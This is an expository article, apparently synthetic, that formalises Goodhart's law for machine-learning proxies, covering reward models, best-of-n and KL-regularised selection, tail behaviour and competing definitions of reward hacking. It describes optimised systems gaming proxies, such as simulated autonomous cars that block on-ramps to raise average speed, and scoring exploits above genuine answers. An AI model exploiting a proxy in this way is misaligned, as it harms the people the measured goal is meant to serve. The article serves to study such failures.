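# Goodhart's law stated formally for machine-learning metrics: the proxy M and the true utility U

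## The proxy M, the true utility U and optimisation pressure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become a less useful guide once people start using it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who stated the idea in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. The law matters in machine learning because developers find much of what they use by searching for whatever scores highest on some metric. This proxy metric, M, stands in for the true utility, U, which is what the developers want, whether or not anyone can measure it.

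Test-set accuracy is a familiar proxy. A team holds back, say, 10,000 labelled examples, runs each candidate model on them and records the share it gets right. The team wants accuracy on the data the model will be used on, which is an average over an unknown distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) defines both quantities for supervised learning. U (the paper's G) is the model's expected performance over the unknown distribution, and M is its average performance over a finite sample, which people maximise because they can compute it. The paper's sample is the training set, but a test set has the same form.

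A reward model's score is another kind of proxy. A reward model is usually a language model that developers fine-tune on pairs of responses that people have compared, until its numerical output predicts which response people prefer. They then optimise a chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Here U is how good a response really is. Human judges could assess this, but having them assess every response generated during training would be far too slow and expensive. U also depends on whose judgement counts, since a hurried rater may prefer an answer that the developer would not. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) treats human preference as the "golden" reward and the reward model as its proxy. Experimenters often use a larger reward model in place of U so that they have something to measure.

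### A footnote about money

Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Goodhart to find out whether incomes and interest rates could predict the demand for money. It seemed that they could, and the Bank used the result as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could control the money supply. The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 lending and broad money grew much faster than incomes and interest rates implied, and Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the estimated relation broke down within a couple of years. He attributed much of the breakdown to the change of regime, which had led banks to compete for deposits by offering far more attractive rates, though critics blamed lax policy. The relation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main indicator, stayed stable. Goodhart saw a similar pattern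 in most developed countries, where the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred definition of money.

Goodhart included that observation in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The memoir calls this a jocular footnote and gives a stronger version, in which the regularity "will collapse".

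The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the best-known version of the law in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British higher education: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written much the same in a book chapter the year before. The psychologist Donald Campbell had also stated a similar law about social indicators, arguably before Goodhart.

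Neither sentence defines its terms. Goodhart's gives no unit for pressure and no test for collapse. Strathern's does not specify what counts as a measure, when a measure has become a target, or whether ceasing to be good means that M stops tracking U or that U itself gets worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes in a footnote that nobody formally laid out the original terms, so its categories do not match what the originals discussed.

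Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) formalise one reading of the law in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. They consider a statistician who fits a prediction model to clean data and then publishes it, after which the people it scores alter their own data at a cost. Suppose the model puts a weight b on some input, and shifting that input by a costs ca²/2. The shift raises a person's predicted score by ba, so the best shift is a = b/c, which inflates the prediction by b²/c. This is gaming, which requires people who respond to the metric. A proxy can also fail without gaming because, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, selecting for a noisy score also selects for the noise. The model below describes that kind of selection.

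### Error, noise ratio and correlation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang begin with a set of candidates, which may be answers, policies (rules for producing outputs) or whole trained models, and a probability distribution over them. This base distribution describes the candidates before anyone selects on M. For a chatbot, it is the distribution of responses to a given prompt before any optimisation against the reward model. For a benchmark, it is the distribution of models that a team might have trained. These models may already have had considerable training, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest networks trained for 100,000 steps from random weights.

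Each candidate has a U and an M, and the error ξ is the difference between them:

M = U + ξ

This holds for any proxy, since it only defines the error ξ. It requires M and U to share a unit, though, and a reward model's score has no natural unit. If M and U are positively correlated, we can solve this by scaling U so that the best straight-line fit of M on U has slope one, which makes the error uncorrelated with U. For most of their results, El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the substantive assumption that ξ is independent of U, so knowing how good a candidate is gives no information about its error. This is much stronger than zero correlation. A reward model that scores good answers reliably and bad ones erratically would violate it, even if its errors on the bad ones averaged zero.

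The noise ratio ε is the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of U, over the base distribution. Under independence it fixes the correlation ρ between M and U. Write σ² for the variance of U, so that the variance of ξ is ε²σ². Then:

Cov(M, U) = Var(U) + Cov(ξ, U) = σ² + 0 = σ²

Var(M) = Var(U) + Var(ξ) = σ²(1 + ε²)

ρ = σ² / (σ · σ√(1 + ε²)) = 1/√(1 + ε²)

When the error is as large as the signal (ε = 1), the correlation between M and U is 0.71. At ε = 0.48 the correlation is 0.90, and most people would call M an excellent proxy, although the error still supplies about 19% of its variance. A correlation of 0.99 requires an ε of about 0.14.

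These figures depend on both the proxy and the pool of candidates. On the test set of 10,000 examples, models with true accuracy near 80% have measured accuracies with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points, due to the random draw of examples. (Models tested on the same examples share some of this error, which we ignore for now.) If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, ε is 0.2 and ρ is 0.98. If the candidates are close variants of one another, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the same test gives an ε of 1 and a ρ of only 0.71. A benchmark that reliably separates good models from bad ones may therefore rank the good ones poorly.

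### Three ways to favour high M

Optimisation pressure is the strength with which a procedure favours high M. The simplest procedure sets a threshold t and discards every candidate with M below t. The remaining candidates make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and raising t shrinks q. If M is normally distributed, t is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean when keeping the top 10%, and 2.33 when keeping the top 1%. Manheim and Garrabrant use this model, as do El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who study how ρ_q, the correlation between M and U among the remaining candidates, changes as q shrinks.

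Best-of-n draws n candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest M. With n = 1 there is no optimisation pressure. As n grows, the winner comes from higher in the distribution of M, on average from the 91st percentile when n is 10 and from the 99th when n is 100. Developers use best-of-n when chatbots answer users. The model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A team that trains n models and releases the one with the best test score is also doing best-of-n.

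Reweighting keeps every candidate but changes the odds. It multiplies each candidate's base probability by exp(M/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one candidate scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of exp(1/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so lowering β raises the pressure. Nobody can do this over all possible responses, but reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a chatbot against a reward model, aims at exactly this distribution.

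### KL divergence

A threshold, a number of samples and a β are not comparable as they stand. The common scale is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, K, between the optimised distribution π and the base distribution π₀:

K = average, over candidates y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y))

K is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The logarithm inside the average is the information that a single draw provides for telling the two distributions apart, a definition that QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* attributes to Kullback and Leibler (1951). K is zero when optimisation has changed nothing. A threshold that keeps a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of everything it keeps by 1/q, so K = log(1/q). Keeping the top 1% gives K = 4.61 nats.

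For best-of-n, replace each candidate by its rank in the base distribution, a number u between 0 and 1. A random candidate's u has a uniform distribution. The largest of n such numbers has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the log ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u under that density is −1/n. Hence

K = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1000. Each tenfold increase in sampling adds about 2.3 nats, so increasing this kind of pressure quickly requires many more samples.

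The formula assumes that ranks are continuous, with no ties and no repeated draws, a condition that much of the literature left unstated. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most produce the better output every time, so K never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The paper also shows that if no single output has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For answers a paragraph long, δ may be tiny, and at one in a billion with n = 1000 the overshoot is below 0.002 nats, but for yes-or-no answers the formula is useless. Mroueh proves that it is exact when the reward has a continuous, strictly increasing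 distribution function and no two outputs share a score.

KL divergence also explains the exponential in the reweighting rule. Suppose a developer wants high M without straying far from the starting model, and so maximises the average M minus βK. Let π_β be the reweighted distribution and Z its normalising constant. Substituting M = β log(π_β/π₀) + β log Z turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π_β and positive otherwise. So π_β maximises the objective, and no other distribution with the same K has a higher average M.

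How much better is it? Suppose M is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reweighting then shifts the whole distribution up by 1/β without changing its shape, at a cost of 1/(2β²) nats. Setting all three procedures to the same K gives these averages of M:

| K (nats) | Threshold | Best-of-n | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.28 (top 24.6%) | 1.54 (n = 10) | 1.67 (β = 0.60) |
| 3.62 | 2.31 (top 2.7%) | 2.51 (n = 100) | 2.69 (β = 0.37) |
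| 5.91 | 3.08 (top 0.27%) | 3.24 (n = 1000) | 3.44 (β = 0.29) |

The differences are modest, which partly justifies using whichever of the three models is easiest to calculate with. The reweighting column is √(2K), and Mroueh proves that this is an upper bound for a whole class of rewards. If the tails of M under the base distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance s², no procedure can raise the average of M by more than √(2s²K). Exceeding this bound requires heavier tails. The bound applies to the gain in M, and U may change differently.

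### Light and heavy tails

Human heights have a light tail, and the tallest of ten thousand adults will be perhaps a fifth taller than the average. City sizes have a heavy tail. If ten thousand towns and cities follow the old rule of thumb that the nth largest has 1/n the population of the largest, the largest has about a thousand times the average population.

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential, whatever its rate. For a standard normal variable, going from x = 5 to x = 10 cuts that probability by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶. For a power law in which the probability falls as 1/x³, the same step cuts it by a factor of 8, as does every later doubling of x. An exponential distribution is the borderline case and counts as light-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite claims that heavy tails are ubiquitous in language,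 networks and economics.

If M has a heavy upper tail and no maximum, the average of exp(M/β) is infinite for every β, so the weights in the reweighting rule cannot be normalised. A real system has finitely many outputs, so the average is finite, but a few extreme scores can dominate it.

The correlation ρ does not reflect any of this, because it was derived from variances alone. Two proxies with the same ε have the same ρ, even if one has normal error and the other's error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom (a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails), scaled to the same standard deviation. The chance that a candidate's error exceeds six standard deviations is about one in a billion for the first proxy and about one in a thousand for the second, so a best-of-1000 search using the second will draw such a candidate more often than not.

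## The law written as a limit

Strathern's sentence does not define what it means for a measure to stop being good. With M = U + ξ, it can mean at least five things, each describing the limit as the threshold t rises towards the highest possible M and the selected fraction q shrinks towards zero. Below, E[U] is the average utility over the base distribution, and E[U | M ≥ t] is the average utility among candidates with M ≥ t.

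- Widening gap: E[M − U | M ≥ t] ends above E[M − U]. M overstates U by more among the selected candidates than it did before selection.
- Vanishing correlation: ρ_q → 0. Among the selected candidates, differences in M carry almost no information about differences in U.
- Plateau: E[U | M ≥ t] ends below max U, the best attainable utility, which may be infinite.
- Return: E[U | M ≥ t] → E[U]. The selected candidates are no better on average than candidates picked at random.
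- Harm: E[U | M ≥ t] ends below E[U], and in the worst case at min U, the lowest possible utility.

People cite Goodhart's law for all of these, but not all of them justify stopping optimisation. A developer who finds that a reward model's scores have become inflated has found a widening gap between M and U, but the responses may still be getting better. The developer has reason to stop if further optimisation does harm by making the responses worse.

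### Which claims follow from which

Return and harm cannot both occur. Either one implies a plateau, since the average candidate is worse than the best one unless all are equally good. Either one also implies a widening gap, because selection has raised the average M but not the average U.

If M has no upper limit, a plateau in U implies a widening gap M − U. The selected candidates average at least t on M, so if their average U levels off at L, the gap is at least t − L. If M has a ceiling, a plateau need not imply a widening gap. Suppose U is uniform between 0 and 1, and M equals U up to a cap of 0.5. The candidates tied at the top average 0.75 on U, which is a plateau, but M understates their U by an average of 0.25, compared with 0.125 over the whole pool.

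The reverse implications mostly fail. For example, the gap between M and U can widen without their correlation vanishing. Suppose U follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and M = U², so that M exaggerates high utility but never misranks candidates. Over the base distribution, M exceeds U by 1 on average, and their correlation is 0.89. Among candidates with M ≥ 100, the average M is 122 and the average U is 11, a gap of 111. The correlation among these candidates is 0.997, and it approaches 1 as the threshold t rises further.

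If U and ξ are independent and both normal, the correlation does vanish, but E[U | M ≥ t] does not plateau. With a noise ratio ε of 1, it is roughly t/2 for large t, so it rises without limit. Both results hold because the selected candidates' scores are bunched just above t. The noise is large compared with the small differences between their scores, but a higher t still raises the expected utility of all of them.

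E[U | M ≥ t] can level off without falling back. Let U again be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the error be exponential. When an exponential variable exceeds a level, its average excess is the same whatever the level, so once t passes 1, raising it no longer changes the mix of good and bad candidates that get through. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that E[U | M ≥ t] is constant from there on. For a proxy with a correlation of 0.90, it stays at 0.86 when selecting the top 14% or fewer, well above the 0.5 of a random pick but below the maximum of 1.

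With a power-law error instead of an exponential one, U rises at first and then falls back to 0.5, its value without selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that U also returns to its value without selection for a broad class of independent errors whose tails are sufficiently heavier than that of U.

Whatever the tails look like, selection under any of these errors cannot push the average U below E[U], because ξ is independent of U in every case. A better candidate is as likely as a worse one to get a large positive error and needs a smaller one to clear the threshold, so it gets through at least as often.

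Selecting for high M does harm only if the errors in M favour bad candidates. Suppose that 99 candidates in 100 are ordinary, with U uniform between 0 and 1 and M = U. The remaining one is an exploit, with U uniform between −1 and 0 and M = 1 − U, so the worst exploits get the highest scores. M and U have a correlation of 0.77 over the whole pool, but the top 1% by M consists entirely of exploits, with an average U of −0.5. As t approaches 2, the average U of candidates with M ≥ t approaches −1, the minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where E[U | M ≥ t] → −∞ even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of U.

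Vanishing correlation is separate from this chain. In the normal case, the correlation vanishes but there is no plateau. Harm occurs without vanishing correlation in the pool of exploits, because M and U have a correlation of exactly −1 among the exploits, however few of them survive.

### Imperfect proxies that do no damage

No claim on the list holds for every imperfect proxy. For example, if M = U + 3, the gap is 3 at every threshold, the correlation is always 1, and the candidates with the highest M also have the highest U.

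Strong selection can also remove errors that are more clearly imperfections than a constant error is. Suppose a reward model scores good answers exactly and bad ones erratically, but never scores a bad answer above a good one. Its scores may correlate poorly with U over the base distribution. Strong selection then discards every candidate with an error, leaving only those for which M equals U.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effect of selecting for noise "cannot be avoided", and that an inexact metric necessarily diverges from the goal in the tail. The erratic reward model is a counterexample. Even independent noise does not always have a lasting effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that ρ_q → 1 when U and ξ both follow power laws and U has the heavier tail. In that case, the top scorers rank highest because of their U. If the exponents of the two densities differ by more than one, the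 gap also shrinks back to its starting value.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation between M and U in a reference distribution does not establish that maximising M will maximise U. It adds that this does not mean every proxy becomes harmful or that more optimisation always makes U worse.

### Published names for the claims

Researchers have given some of these outcomes conflicting names. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify them mainly by the correlation between M and U among the selected. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies them mainly by what happens to U, and reuses two of the earlier terms with new meanings. In the table, "selected U" means E[U | M ≥ t].

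| Term | Used by | Condition under strong selection | Corresponding claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | ρ_q is near zero | Vanishing correlation |
| Strong | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | ρ_q is negative | No exact match |
| Infinite | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Selected U → −∞ | Harm, without a floor |
| No Goodhart | Majka and El-Mhamdi | ρ_q stays positive, selected U → max U | No plateau, return or harm |
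| Benign | Majka and El-Mhamdi | ρ_q → 0, selected U → max U | Vanishing correlation without a plateau |
| Weak | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Selected U stays under a bound below max U | Plateau |
| Strong | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Selected U → min U | Harm, at its worst |
| Catastrophic | Kwa and colleagues | Selected U → E[U] | Return |

In the 2024 paper, "strong" means a negative correlation, while in the formal definitions of the 2025 paper it means that U goes to its minimum. The case of uniform U with power-law error is strong by the first definition because its correlation turns negative. It is only weak by the second because U returns to 0.5, which is below its maximum of 1 but well above its minimum of 0. It is also catastrophic in the sense of Kwa and colleagues.

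What does a negative correlation imply about U? The covariance among the selected candidates can be written as a sum over all stricter thresholds s:

Cov(M, U | M ≥ t) = ∫ₜ^∞ P(M ≥ s | M ≥ t) · (E[U | M ≥ s] − E[U | M ≥ t]) ds

The probabilities are never negative, so if the covariance is negative, the bracket must be negative for some s. A negative correlation therefore means that some stricter threshold yields a lower average U than the current one. It does not mean that average U has fallen, or will ever fall, below its value before selection.

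The term "weak" is also ambiguous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a weak Goodhart's law in words as one where over-optimising the metric is useless for the true goal, but their formula for it is a correlation near zero. The description and the formula disagree in the normal case, where the correlation vanishes while U rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi introduced "benign" for this situation, but their definitions, as written, also put it under "no Goodhart", because the correlation stays positive as it approaches zero.

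The same confusion appears in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), which draws on both papers. It claims that optimisation becomes useless when the correlation falls to zero, but the normal case contradicts this. It uses "benign" for a U with a heavier tail than the error, a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi list as no Goodhart. It uses "strong" for a negative correlation combined with a falling U.

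"Catastrophic" has at least two meanings. For Kwa and colleagues, it means that optimisation has achieved nothing because U ends at the base model's level. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for cases where U goes to its lowest possible value. A reader who applies the second meaning to Kwa and colleagues' result will be far too alarmed by it.

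The closest published definition of harm itself, in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), compares two policies instead of taking a limit. A proxy must correlate positively with U under some base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves a lower U than the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of traffic. M is the average speed of all vehicles, U is minus their total commuting time, and the base policy imitates human drivers. When the autonomous cars are optimised for M, they block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic moves freely while the vehicles on the ramps wait indefinitely. U drops from about −2,300 to about −57,400.

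### Why M and U part

Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories answer a different question. They classify the causes of the divergence, whatever its eventual size.

In the regressional case, the cause is noise. Candidates with a high M tend to have both a high U and a lucky error, so U is predictably lower than M. In the extremal case, selection moves into a region where the relation between M and U differs from the one people observed. They may have fitted a straight line to a curve that looked straight over the range of their data. Or the relation itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for.

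The causal category covers people who intervene on the system instead of selecting from it. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises M without changing what they have learned. Less obviously, a teacher might train general test-taking skill, which is one reason scores on two different tests correlate. After that, the remaining correlation comes from other factors and will probably be lower. The adversarial category covers cases where another agent has its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the possibly apocryphal story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

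Independent noise is always a regressional cause, but the limit it produces depends on the distributions. If U and the noise are both normal, the mean of U rises without limit. If U is uniform, its mean levels off under exponential noise and returns to its starting value, E[U], under power-law noise. The teacher who alters the grades also leaves the mean of U at E[U], with no heavy tail involved, so the limit does not identify the cause.

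Even in the extremal category, optimizing M need not lower U in the end. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of a changed relation, U = M + x up to some boundary and U = M + y beyond it. If y is smaller than x, U drops by x − y at the boundary. After that, U rises point for point with M again, and it more than recovers the loss if M can go high enough.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) mixes the two questions. It keeps the names of the causes but defines regressional as a correlation that degrades under pressure, and extremal as outcomes that get worse past a threshold. Power-law noise would then be extremal, because U falls after its peak, while the model with a single step down would not clearly qualify. Keeping the causes separate is useful because they need different remedies. For example, averaging repeated measurements reduces noise but doesn't stop a teacher from altering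 grades.

The five formulas are also limited because E[U | M ≥ t] is an average over part of a fixed pool of candidates. When an intervention or a reacting agent changes the pool, a calculation based on the old pool no longer predicts the result. The formulas still make sense if the new pool is used as the base distribution, but usually nobody has observed that pool in advance.

### How the base distribution changes the answer

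Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. Letting both trains go straight has a U of 0.9, the two ways of diverting one train have a U of 0.7 and 0.4, and diverting both causes a crash, with a U of 0. M matches U for the first three options but is 1 for the crash, so maximising M always produces the crash.

Whether M looks like a good proxy depends on the base distribution. If all four settings are equally likely, the correlation between M and U is −0.13, and nobody would adopt M. If crashes make up 1% of the distribution and the other settings 33% each, the correlation is 0.89. If crashes never occur in the distribution, the correlation is 1, and selection within that distribution, however strong, never reveals a problem.

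To remove this dependence, Cross and colleagues count a proxy as catastrophic only if U goes to its minimum from every starting distribution that gives each state some probability, and under every optimiser. They prove that in a world with finitely many states, a strict enough limit on how often M and U may differ rules out every proxy that meets this severe condition. In their continuous model, no such limit is enough. However strictly a training process guarantees that M and U rarely differ by more than a small tolerance, some catastrophic proxy satisfies the guarantee, essentially because one can add a very thin spike to M at the worst state. This shows that dangerous proxies exist but, as they acknowledge, does not indicate how often training would produce one.

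The base distribution also sets the standard against which return and harm are judged. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two standards. The first is the best that a policy can do without any information about the environment or U. For example, a humanoid robot running a random neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The second is the best result of giving an extremely capable agent a reward function unrelated to U, which may lead it to rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. An outcome can be far below the first standard and still above the second, so "worse than no optimisation" means little unless the no-optimisation case is specified.

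### Where on the way trouble starts

A limit describes the end of the road only. Return to the pool in which one candidate in 100 is an exploit, and compare it with a pool in which exploits are one in a million. Both end with U at −1. The average U along the way is as follows:

| Selected fraction | Exploits 1 in 100 | Exploits 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Top 20% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
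| Top 10% | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Top 1% | −0.50 | 0.99 |
| Top one in a million | −1.00 | −0.50 |

In the first pool, U peaks at about 0.84, when the top 17% of candidates remain. In the second, U is still rising at the top 1% and peaks at 0.998, when about one candidate in 600 remains. A best-of-1000 search almost always returns an exploit from the first pool, but does so in only about one in a thousand searches of the second. The two proxies have the same limit, but for most purposes the first is terrible and the second is excellent.

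Even with heavy tails, the correlation between M and U may not turn negative until selection is extreme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case where both densities are power laws, with the density of U falling off as the seventh power and that of the error as the 3.5th. The correlation turns negative only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million. They list a theory of what happens before the limit as an open problem.

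For language models, the limit is also partly an idealization. Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores are bounded and cannot strictly have a heavy tail. Taken literally, the limit of E[U | M ≥ t] is then the U of the highest-scoring response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and no search comes close to covering them. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a distribution as heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its actual range. This is sensible, but it makes the limit an approximation to behaviour at high, finite pressure, and the accuracy of that approximation has to be checked.

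Marklund and colleagues study a model that assumes, among other things, that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. In this model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than an uninformed policy unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about U. They say this result "formalizes Goodhart's Law". They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law in the same model. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy with some limited amount of pressure beats the uninformed policy.

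Finding that amount is the hard part. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because it depends on the tail of an error distribution that nobody can specify. Their argument is persuasive for the pool with one exploit in a million. A team examining a thousand random candidates would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing an exploit, and U would improve at every pressure the team was likely to test. The argument is less persuasive for the other pool, where a thousand random candidates would include about ten exploits, and anyone able to judge U would notice them before optimising.

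## Normally distributed error: the correlation vanishes while utility keeps rising

For some proxies, selecting harder on M always keeps raising expected U. This happens, for example, when U and ξ are independent and both normal. Normal error is a natural first assumption for many metrics, because a score that averages over thousands of test questions has an approximately normal error. However, the approximation is less accurate in the tail of the distribution, where strong selection operates, than near the centre.

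### What a score predicts

Measure M and U from their averages, and let the standard deviation of U be the unit. U then has variance 1, ξ has variance ε², and M has variance 1 + ε². A candidate with utility u scores m only if its error is m − u, so the probability density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−u²/2 − (m − u)²/(2ε²))

The exponent is quadratic in u and peaks at u = m/(1 + ε²). Among candidates that score m, U is therefore normal with its average at the peak:

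E[U | M = m] = m/(1 + ε²) = ρ²m

The second equality uses ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²). The variance of U around this average is ε²/(1 + ε²), or 1 − ρ², for every m.

With ε = 1, a candidate that scores 4 most likely has a U of 2 and an error of 2. That combination is about 55 times as likely as a U of 0 with an error of 4, because under a normal distribution, unlike a heavy-tailed one, each further step from the average reduces the probability density by a larger factor than the last.

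Since ρ² is below 1, a candidate's expected U is closer to the average than its score is, an effect called regression to the mean. At ρ = 0.9, a candidate that scores 3 has an expected U of 2.43. If the team tests it again with an independent error, its expected second score is also 2.43, even though the candidate hasn't changed. For the same reason, low scorers have an expected U above their score. The expected gap between M and U grows in proportion to the score, as (1 − ρ²)m.

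### Why the correlation collapses

The result above splits every candidate's utility into a part that M predicts and a remainder R:

U = ρ²M + R

R has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ² at every score, so it is independent of M. Selection on M narrows the range of M but does not change the distribution of R.

Let v be the variance of M among the selected as a fraction of its variance in the base distribution, which is 1/ρ². Among the selected:

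Var(M) = v/ρ²

Cov(M, U) = ρ² · v/ρ² = v

Var(U) = ρ²v + 1 − ρ²

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

ρ_q = ρ√v / √(ρ²v + 1 − ρ²)

To find v, let z be the threshold in standard deviations of M and let h = φ(z)/q, where φ is the standard normal density. Then h is the average standardised score of the selected candidates, and v = 1 + zh − h². For the top 1%, z is 2.33, h is 2.67 and v is 0.097. At ρ = 0.9, the numerator of ρ_q is 0.28 and the denominator is 0.52, so the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.54.

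| Selected fraction (ρ = 0.9) | Spread of M, relative to base | ρ_q | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Top 50% | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.65 | 1.58 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.40 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 3.03 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.23 | 0.43 | 3.56 |
| Top one in a million | 0.19 | 0.36 | 4.45 |

Psychologists call this effect range restriction. If a university admits only applicants with very high test scores, the scores will do little to predict which of its students get the best grades, even if they predict grades well among all applicants.

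The slope of U on M does not change. At ρ = 0.9, one more point of M predicts 0.81 more points of U, both among all candidates and among the top one in a million. The correlation falls only because the selected candidates differ so little in M that R accounts for most of the differences in their U.

For very small q, v is close to 1/z², z is close to √(2 ln(1/q)), and the term ρ²v becomes negligible. The formula then reduces to

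ρ_q ≈ 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/q)))

This is the leading form of Theorem 2 in El-Mhamdi and Hoang. The full theorem also subtracts ln ln(1/q²) and ln 2π under the root. They call the result a very weak Goodhart's law because the correlation declines so slowly. Halving it eventually requires raising 1/q to the fourth power, for example by going from one candidate in a thousand to one in a trillion.

At ordinary pressures the limiting formula is inaccurate. For ρ = 0.9 it gives 0.68 for the top 1% and 0.48 for the top 0.01%, where the exact values are 0.54 and 0.43. The full formula is even less accurate, giving 0.91 and 0.56. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb that M and U stay positively correlated as long as q is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). This threshold is 12% for ρ = 0.9 and about one in 50 billion for ρ = 0.99. But the exact correlation is positive at every q, and at those two thresholds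 it is still 0.66 and 0.71. The rule therefore marks the point where the correlation has become noticeably weaker.

### Utility has no ceiling

Averaging E[U | M = m] = ρ²m over the selected candidates shows that their average U is ρ² times their average M. Under a threshold t, the average M is at least t, so the average U is at least ρ²t and rises without limit. The same proportion holds for the winner of a best-of-n search. With ε = 1, where the error is as large as the signal, the averages are:

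| n | M of the winner | U of the winner | U if one could select on U itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half of the winner's expected score is error. As the search widens, the expected error grows from 1.09 to 2.29, and the winner's expected utility grows by the same amount. Selecting by M gives 71% of the utility gain that selecting by U would give, a fraction equal to ρ. The loss is greater when measured in candidates searched, since searching 100 candidates by M does about as well as searching 16 by U.

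Larger searches also make the winner less likely to have a below-average U. With ε = 1, a winner z standard deviations above average on M has a below-average U with probability P(Z > z), where Z is a standard normal variable. This probability equals the fraction of the base distribution that would score higher on M. For the best of n, that fraction is 1/(n + 1) on average, so the winner's U is below average in about 9% of searches with n = 10, 1% with n = 100 and 0.1% with n = 1000.

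A vanishing correlation is therefore not evidence of harm by itself, and when the error is normal, a developer who stops optimising because of it gives up utility. The extra computation is a better reason to stop, since going from 100 to 1000 samples raises the average U by only 0.52. If the average U fell as optimisation pressure on M rose, independent normal error could not fully explain the proxy's faults.

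Majka and El-Mhamdi prove both limits for normal variables, including cases where U and ξ are correlated. Their result for U assumes that U has a larger variance than ξ, but this condition is unnecessary when the two are independent. For example, at ε = 3 the correlation in the base distribution is only 0.32, but expected U still rises by a tenth of a point for each extra point of M, however high M is.

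Selection can also keep working when U is not normal. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms in which a firm's skill (U) is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Its performance (M) is its skill plus a standard normal luck term that never changes. Each period, the worst-performing 10% leave and new firms replace them. The proportion of skilled firms kept rising over 100 periods because, with normal luck, higher performance is always stronger evidence of skill. The odds that a firm with performance m is skilled are exp(m − ½) to 1, so a performance of 2 implies an 82% chance of skill and a performance of 4 implies 97%.

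### The optimizer's curse

The winner's score is still a poor estimate of its utility. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that decision makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. Each estimate may be as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest one is more likely to be too high.

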